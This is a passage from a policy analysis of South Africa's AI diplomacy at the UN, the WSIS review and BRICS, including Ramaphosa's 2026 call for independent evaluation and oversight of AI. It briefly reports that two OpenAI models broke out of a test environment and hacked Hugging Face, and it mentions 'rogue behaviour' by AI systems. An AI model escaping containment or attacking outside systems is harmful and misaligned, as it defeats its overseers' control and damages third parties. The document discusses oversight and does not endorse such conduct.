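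South Africa did not vote against the list of experts for the UN AI panel or abstain. This is weaker evidence of support than in the military vote, because 72 of the 193 members cast no vote and South Africa may have been one of them. The full list in UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* includes Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria. allAfrica's *South Africa: Government Congratulates Prof Marivate* carried a government statement congratulating him on the Secretary-General's recommendation.

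Marivate also sits on the group reviewing South Africa's draft AI policy, so he is well placed to bring the panel's findings into the national debate. He does not represent the government in New York or Geneva, because panel members serve in a personal capacity. Members serve for three years, and at least five others are from African countries.

#### The first Global Dialogue

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel had published a preliminary report beforehand. Uruguay, again speaking for the G77, welcomed the report's finding that computing power, data and expertise remain concentrated in few hands.

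The Group of 77 (2026) asked for capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, including technology transfer and support for universities and regulators. It asked members to put the voluntary funding options into practice. It also wanted the dialogue to produce partnerships and practical help, and UN agencies to coordinate their AI work better.

The Compact's work on funding has moved slowly. A fund was proposed in April 2024, and funding options were requested in September 2024. The Secretary-General has since reported on those options, but in July 2026 the G77 was still asking for them to be used. Any contributions would be voluntary.

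The statement is close to South Africa's position. The bloc called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and described the UN as the most legitimate place to discuss it. If South Africa also spoke for itself in Geneva, its remarks attracted little notice.

Before the meeting, Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* advised African delegations to arrive with a common position based on the AU's Continental AI Strategy. Without one, it argued, each country would have to deal separately with larger powers whose rules differ. Most of the G77's members are not African, so its statement understandably does not mention the AU strategy. As a result, speaking through the G77 does not give South Africa a way to promote the strategy, which it has endorsed.

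### The 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society

The clearest account of South Africa's difficulties comes from the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which was only partly about AI. The summit met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 to agree how the internet and other technologies should serve development. South Africa had a leading role in both phases, according to Research ICT Africa, and hoped to recover it in the review.

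South Africa consulted widely at home and prepared a national report for the review. It also asked to be one of the two countries running the review, but the UN chose others. South Africa chaired a high-level event in July 2025, and Malatsi spoke at the opening of the final meeting in New York that December. He mainly argued that the summit's process should remain the UN's principal framework for digital development, even as AI and other technologies changed the field.

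South Africa had less influence on the wording. By the time the first draft came out, its officials were so busy with the country's G20 presidency that they made few substantive proposals on the text. Research ICT Africa also blames poor coordination. It argues that the foreign ministry and the departments responsible for communications and science could have brought in more outside experts, which would also have been consistent with the government's stated belief in working with civil society.

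The G77's papers were late throughout the negotiations, and its members disagreed on human rights and gender equality. Research ICT Africa is sympathetic to many of the bloc's aims but criticises its methods, writing that countries with less power "can simply not afford inadequate preparation".

Finance was again the main disappointment. South Africa wanted specific ways to pay for digital infrastructure and training in poorer countries. The final document left the matter to a task force led by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for telecommunications. Rich governments appeared to fear that a serious discussion would lead to new demands for aid, and many already had programmes of their own, such as the European Union's Global Gateway. Research ICT Africa replies that twenty years of relying mainly on private investment had not closed the gap.

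South Africa and the G77 also wanted governments to have a larger role in the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where states, companies and civil society discuss the internet without making binding decisions. They hoped to connect its conclusions to formal UN decision-making. Research ICT Africa thought rich countries were not very open to the idea.

Britain had given the reason for their resistance during the talks on the Compact, arguing that the existing model had helped to keep the internet free, open and unified. A government that worries about online censorship may reasonably hesitate to give states more control. At the review, South Africa's representatives supported human rights online but also emphasised national sovereignty and non-interference, which probably did little to ease such worries.

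Most of South Africa's concerns appear somewhere in the final text of the Global Digital Compact. The government strongly supported the Compact but also joined a G77 statement that criticised the process. Research ICT Africa complains that it contains little about what states must do.

Preparation should be easier to improve than funding. South African officials have more time now that the country's G20 presidency is over, and the G77 could submit its papers earlier. But better preparation would not by itself persuade richer countries to pay.

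### Nkosi's request in September 2026

In September 2026, Ambassador Nkosi asked for a commitment to develop a global AI framework, which was broader than most of what the G77 had sought. His reasons also differed in emphasis. In his interview with Molobela, he spoke of "uncontrolled models and some rogue behaviour by AI systems" and pointed out that technology companies themselves had called for slower development.

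Channel Africa reported that other governments agreed AI needed attention but differed on what to do. Singapore suggested a treaty and a dedicated international AI institution. Britain preferred global principles and standards, and China spoke of sharing AI's benefits more widely.

India defended each country's right to develop AI according to its own priorities. Malaysia's foreign minister complained that developing countries could end up hosting data centres "while decisions about AI are made elsewhere". President Trump said he was "not going to stifle growth" of AI.

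Nkosi's proposal therefore faced obstacles beyond American opposition. Although India and South Africa both belong to the G77, a framework strong enough to control dangerous systems would limit the national freedom that India was defending. In its Geneva statement, the G77 had asked for international support and respect for national sovereignty, but it had not settled how much sovereignty its members would give up. Nkosi could have made agreement easier by saying which decisions he wanted made internationally.

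Channel Africa's 1 October summary of the week lists the national positions but no joint commitment of the kind Nkosi had requested. The Assembly's session continues until September 2027, so South Africa still has time to submit a draft resolution. The next session is due to hold a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, where members could reopen the questions of finance and technology transfer.

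## The equity argument and the call for checks on powerful AI

Nkosi's warning about uncontrolled models was fairly new for a South African diplomat. The country's officials had mostly treated AI governance as a matter of fairness between rich and poor countries, and fairness is still the larger part of their case. They make it in pieces, across many speeches. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

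1. A few countries hold most of the world's computing power, data and AI skills.
2. Africans live with the effects of AI systems that they had little part in designing.
3. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
4. So African countries should share in decisions about AI, and should receive money and training that let them take part properly.

The claim about concentration is the easiest to support. Africa hosts about 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), published by the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), a think tank in Johannesburg. The paper gives no source for the figure, so it is better treated as a rough estimate. But the true share would have to be many times larger to match Africa's share of the world's population, which is nearly a fifth. Most of Africa's capacity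 is used to run finished models, not to train new ones.

The South African policy brief *An inclusive BRICS AI strategy empowering small, medium and micro enterprises* (2025) argues that uneven access holds back the growth AI could bring. South Africa has more AI organisations than any other African country and is better off than most of the continent, so the continental figures overstate its disadvantage.

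The claim that people did not choose AI's effects is true of a clerk whose employer replaces her with software, but not of a student who uses a chatbot for homework. SAIIA describes a wider pattern that critics call "tech colonialism", in which developing countries supply data and customers while foreign owners of the infrastructure set the terms.

Even if both claims are right, they do not fully support the conclusion. A country affected by a decision has a good reason to be consulted, but that does not show whether it should get a full vote, a seat on an expert panel or a chance to comment. The request for money needs a further reason, for example that companies profit from African users, or that everyone is safer when more countries can check AI systems. South African officials tend not to separate the two requests, which weakens their case when rich governments are willing to discuss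 participation but not funding.

### Minerals and young workers

Foreign minister Lamola centred his speech to the General Assembly on 24 September 2026 on inequality. He said the richest tenth of people own about 75% of the world's wealth and the poorest half own 2%. He also said African countries had spent roughly as much on servicing debt over the past year as they needed to close their infrastructure financing gap. Data centres and power lines have to be funded from the same limited money.

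In the same speech, as SAnews reported it, Lamola linked AI to Africa's critical minerals, the metals that electronics and clean energy depend on. He said the continent had the world's largest reserves of them and a young population ready to process them at home and to work on AI research. The argument is that Africa has bargaining power because the AI industry needs its minerals, and should use that power to get more for them than the price of ore.

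South Africa mines about 70% of the world's platinum and about 38% of its manganese, according to US Geological Survey figures cited by TechCentral. But the largest use of platinum is in catalytic converters for cars, and most manganese goes into steel, so South Africa has less influence over AI than these percentages suggest. Mining also doesn't train AI researchers, so Lamola's link between minerals and AI depends on the government spending mineral income on universities and computing. He gave no figure for that spending.

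### What Ramaphosa added in New Delhi

Khumalo (2025) reported in *Call for inclusive multilateralism* that Ramaphosa asked for equity, inclusive growth and "technology with humanity" at the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. In New Delhi on 13 September 2026, he still spoke of using AI against poverty, but he also told the other leaders to heed warnings from the developers of the most powerful systems. The risks he listed included cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, mass surveillance, job losses and systems that people might be unable to control.

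The speech's timing helps to explain the change. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach*, and allAfrica's *Ramaphosa Urges Caution On AI Advancements, Echoing Developers* (2026) both connect the speech to that incident and to a call for a slowdown the same weekend by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

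Ramaphosa named Amodei in the speech and agreed with him that AI companies should face formal external checks, audits and government authority. He compared AI with aviation, medicines, nuclear power and banking, where such oversight is normal. He then proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the four things he wanted alongside it:

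- principles to keep AI under meaningful human control
- mandatory reporting of serious incidents
- safeguards that become stronger as AI becomes more capable
- "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing countries

Sovereign capacity means computing, skills and models that a country controls itself. The word "simultaneous" matters because it links the safety proposal to the older argument about equity. Developing countries would not have to wait for rich countries to finish making AI safe before getting their share.

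### How far BRICS had already gone

The proposal went well beyond what BRICS had agreed. At the Rio summit the leaders had issued a statement on the global governance of AI, covering only non-military uses. The main differences are these:

| Subject | BRICS leaders, 2025 | Ramaphosa, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Independent audits for bias; open-source systems that researchers can inspect | Audits of AI companies, government authority over them, and a scientific evaluation mechanism |
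| Human control | Humans keep ultimate authority | Principles for meaningful human control |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Mandatory reporting |
| More capable systems | A "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Safeguards that rise with capability |
| Developing countries | Better access to technology, finance and skills | Investment in sovereign capacity alongside the safeguards |
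| Forum | The United Nations | BRICS, for the evaluation mechanism |

AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In 2025, the BRICS leaders worried mainly that a few actors might own it, which would deepen inequality and create new dependence. They did not discuss the possibility that nobody could control it. But they promised to stay open to revising their guidelines, so South Africa could present its proposal as an amendment.

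Ramaphosa's proposal came too late for the 2026 summit's main text. Leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration on Saturday 12 September, according to SAnews' *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026), and he made his proposal the next day. South African diplomats could have raised the idea earlier, during drafting, but neither SAnews' account of the declaration nor the Chinese state agency's summary, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026), mentions an evaluation mechanism. The Chinese summary's only line on AI is about its "immense opportunities" for growth.

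The declaration gave more support to the equity argument, which is easier for BRICS members to back than a call for an inspector. In the text reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders asked for a larger role in global decisions for developing countries, including those in Africa, and for more nationals of developing countries in senior UN posts. On 27 October, members of BRICS parliaments backed "equitable access to AI for the Global South", according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

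### The Chinese plan

Ramaphosa also said that South Africa agreed with President Xi Jinping's proposal for a BRICS "AI ecosystem". Mzekandaba quotes the remark, and Channel Africa headlined its report *SA President backs China’s proposal for BRICS AI ecosystem*. SAnews quoted the sentences before and after the remark but left it out. Ramaphosa may have added it as he spoke, since Channel Africa also quotes him as saying that "there have been serious incidents already", which is not in the official text.

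Xi's plan is about building AI. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) describes a BRICS open-source community, joint work on large language models (the kind behind chatbots) and training programmes. Xi also offered a shared cloud platform for digital skills and industry. Raj does not mention audits or incident reports.

The two proposals could work together, because outsiders can download and test open models without asking the developer. But BRICS could also adopt the Chinese plan without the South African one. China takes the chair in 2027, according to Al-Monitor's *Xi pushes 'Greater BRICS' economic ties to give bloc larger global role* (2026), and will have the most influence over which proposal gets onto the agenda.

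### Who would test the models?

Ramaphosa did not say who would do the evaluating, where they would work or who would pay them. Testing a frontier model takes skilled engineers, a lot of computing power and access to the model. A committee that reviews existing research needs much less, but the UN's Scientific Panel already does this.

Independent evaluation would be hard to arrange. BRICS works by consensus, so its governments would probably have to agree on the evaluators and could argue over what the evaluators published. China would be in the most awkward position because it is a leading member and its companies build some of the models that most need testing.

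The United States is not in BRICS, and a BRICS declaration cannot oblige a company in California to open its systems. Evaluators could pay for access to American models like any other customer and test what the public uses, but they would not see models before release or the companies' internal records of what went wrong. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased, so an evaluator with a customer's account could not have tested it before the incident.

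Companies might voluntarily give evaluators access, and Amodei's support for outside checks is encouraging. But a company that welcomes an auditor chosen by the US government might still refuse one chosen by a group that includes China and Russia, because detailed access could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

The members' stronger source of leverage is their market. The 11 BRICS countries have about 49.5% of the world's people and 40% of its economic output, according to figures from the Indian presidency reported by SAnews. They could agree to buy only AI systems that had passed an evaluation. Medicine regulation works in a similar way, as foreign manufacturers give their trial data to South Africa's regulator because they want to sell there. For AI, each member would need its own law or purchasing rules, and South Africa has no AI law. Mandatory incident reporting has the same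 gap, since someone needs the legal power to demand reports.

The mechanism would also have to fit with the UN's work. In 2025 the BRICS leaders wrote that countries must avoid duplicating AI governance efforts "at all costs", and promised to help get the Scientific Panel working. A second expert panel that writes reports would be hard to reconcile with that position. A testing body would be easier to defend, because the Scientific Panel does not run its own tests. BRICS could publish the test results for the panel to use alongside results from elsewhere.

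South Africa took a different route on inequality, working with Brazil, Norway and Spain to promote an International Panel on Inequality. Lamola asked the General Assembly to support the panel, and the four countries want a future Assembly resolution on it. An AI evaluation body backed by a similar mix of rich and developing countries might have a better chance of getting American companies to cooperate than one backed by BRICS. It would also let more African states take part, since only three (South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia) are full BRICS members.

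### Neutrality and dependence

Communications minister Malatsi refuses to choose between the United States and China. He told TechCentral in August 2026 that neutrality let the government consider its options "free from geopolitical barriers", and pointed to investment by foreign technology companies as a sign that this approach worked.

The foreign ministry, DIRCO, instead calls South Africa's policy non-alignment in *Non-alignment must not be conflated with neutrality* (2026), which it published in June after public remarks by the US ambassador. Unlike a neutral country, a non-aligned one can still take positions on particular disputes. In practice the two offices agree on the main point, that nobody should press South Africa to take sides.

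South Africa's memberships are less balanced between China and the United States than Malatsi's language. It is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese-led body with 29 founders, about ten of them African. It has not joined Pax Silica, an American pact on chips, energy and minerals that had 24 signatories by August 2026, none of them African. Malatsi indicated that nobody had invited South Africa to join Pax Silica, and had earlier said that the Chinese-led organisation imposed no binding commitments.

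The United States objects to countries joining both. "You can't have it both ways," an official told Reuters, as quoted by TechCentral. According to TechCentral, the greater danger for South Africa is missing the chips and investment that may follow a treaty, rather than missing the treaty itself. Asked how neutrality would protect access to advanced chips, Malatsi said the government would keep trying to preserve access to the best technology, which states an aim but does little to explain how neutrality would help achieve it.

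Malatsi has a better defence in SAIIA's own definition of sovereignty, which is the ability to choose one's dependencies. South Africa will rely on foreign AI for years whatever it signs, and a country with two suppliers can bargain with both. In July 2025 Malatsi visited Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai, and South Africa and China agreed to prepare a memorandum on AI cooperation, Amonimo (2025) reported. He was in California in November 2026. India and the United Arab Emirates have gone further by belonging to both BRICS and Pax Silica.

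But SAIIA is sceptical of sovereignty without infrastructure. It argues that BRICS countries other than China have only "rented" sovereignty, and that pooling their resources is the only credible way to change this. It also thinks leadership abroad depends on capability at home, citing the withdrawn national policy as an example. The criticism is fair, although pooling resources with China could simply make the other countries dependent on China instead.

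### Asking Silicon Valley for investment

Two months after calling for government authority over AI companies, Ramaphosa went to Silicon Valley to seek investment from the same industry. A government that needs a company's data centre has a reason to audit that company less strictly. The company can also make countries compete for the data centre and build it where it faces the least scrutiny.

Ramaphosa's comparison with other industries suggests that regulation need not deter investment. Banks and drug companies invest in countries that regulate them, and clear rules can reassure investors who worry about sudden changes. But South Africa does not yet have such rules for AI. The national AI Action Plan that Ramaphosa announced on his return would be a natural place to set out what foreign AI companies must disclose in exchange for public contracts, land or electricity. Without such terms,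 the visit is hard to reconcile with the New Delhi speech.

International rules would help for the same reason. If several countries asked for the same audit, a company would gain less by threatening to move to a neighbouring country. This is a good argument for Ramaphosa's proposal, and he could make it more often.

### Governments and individuals

The BRICS leaders wrote in 2025 that AI governance should respect sovereignty and operate under national regulatory frameworks. They also mentioned fundamental rights, privacy and protection from discrimination, and endorsed the UNESCO Recommendation. Respecting sovereignty conflicts with protecting these rights when the government itself threatens them. Ramaphosa named mass surveillance among the dangers of AI, but a state with more authority over AI companies may find it easier to obtain the data they hold on its citizens.

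Supporters of digital sovereignty have a serious reply, which is that privacy law needs someone to enforce it, usually a government. A person in Soweto whose data sits on a foreign server has few practical rights if no South African authority can enforce the law against the company.

The reply justifies government power over companies but leaves open who would oversee the government. The independent oversight bodies in the Continental AI Strategy are one answer, and Ramaphosa could have asked for them in his BRICS proposal too. An evaluation mechanism would protect governments more than people if it tested American chatbots but ignored police use of facial recognition in member states.

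### Would the rules slow useful AI?

Some South Africans think their government already worries too much about governance. In an open letter reported by TechCentral, technology investor Stafford Masie warned that the draft national policy put governance ahead of infrastructure and so risked "regulating away" the country's part in the global AI economy. He was writing about domestic policy, before the New Delhi speech, but his concern also applies to international rules and resembles the American objection that regulation would hold back growth.

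Delay does have drawbacks. A clinic short of doctors may gain more from an imperfect diagnostic tool than a hospital in Boston would, so a rule written for Boston could do harm in Limpopo. Long safety procedures also favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. The BRICS leaders raised a similar concern in 2025 when they warned against technical standards that keep out smaller firms and developing economies.

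Ramaphosa's proposal answers part of the objection by tying safeguards to capability. A small firm with a crop-disease app should face few new duties, while the developer of a model that can hack other companies should face many. An evaluation could still affect the small firm somewhat if it delayed the release of a frontier model the app relied on. The firm could usually keep using the older version in the meantime, so the effect on most such products would be modest.

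Masie's point about infrastructure is harder to answer. Ramaphosa asked for both investment and safeguards, but an incident-reporting rule costs far less than a data centre, so governments may well agree on the rule and postpone the data centre.
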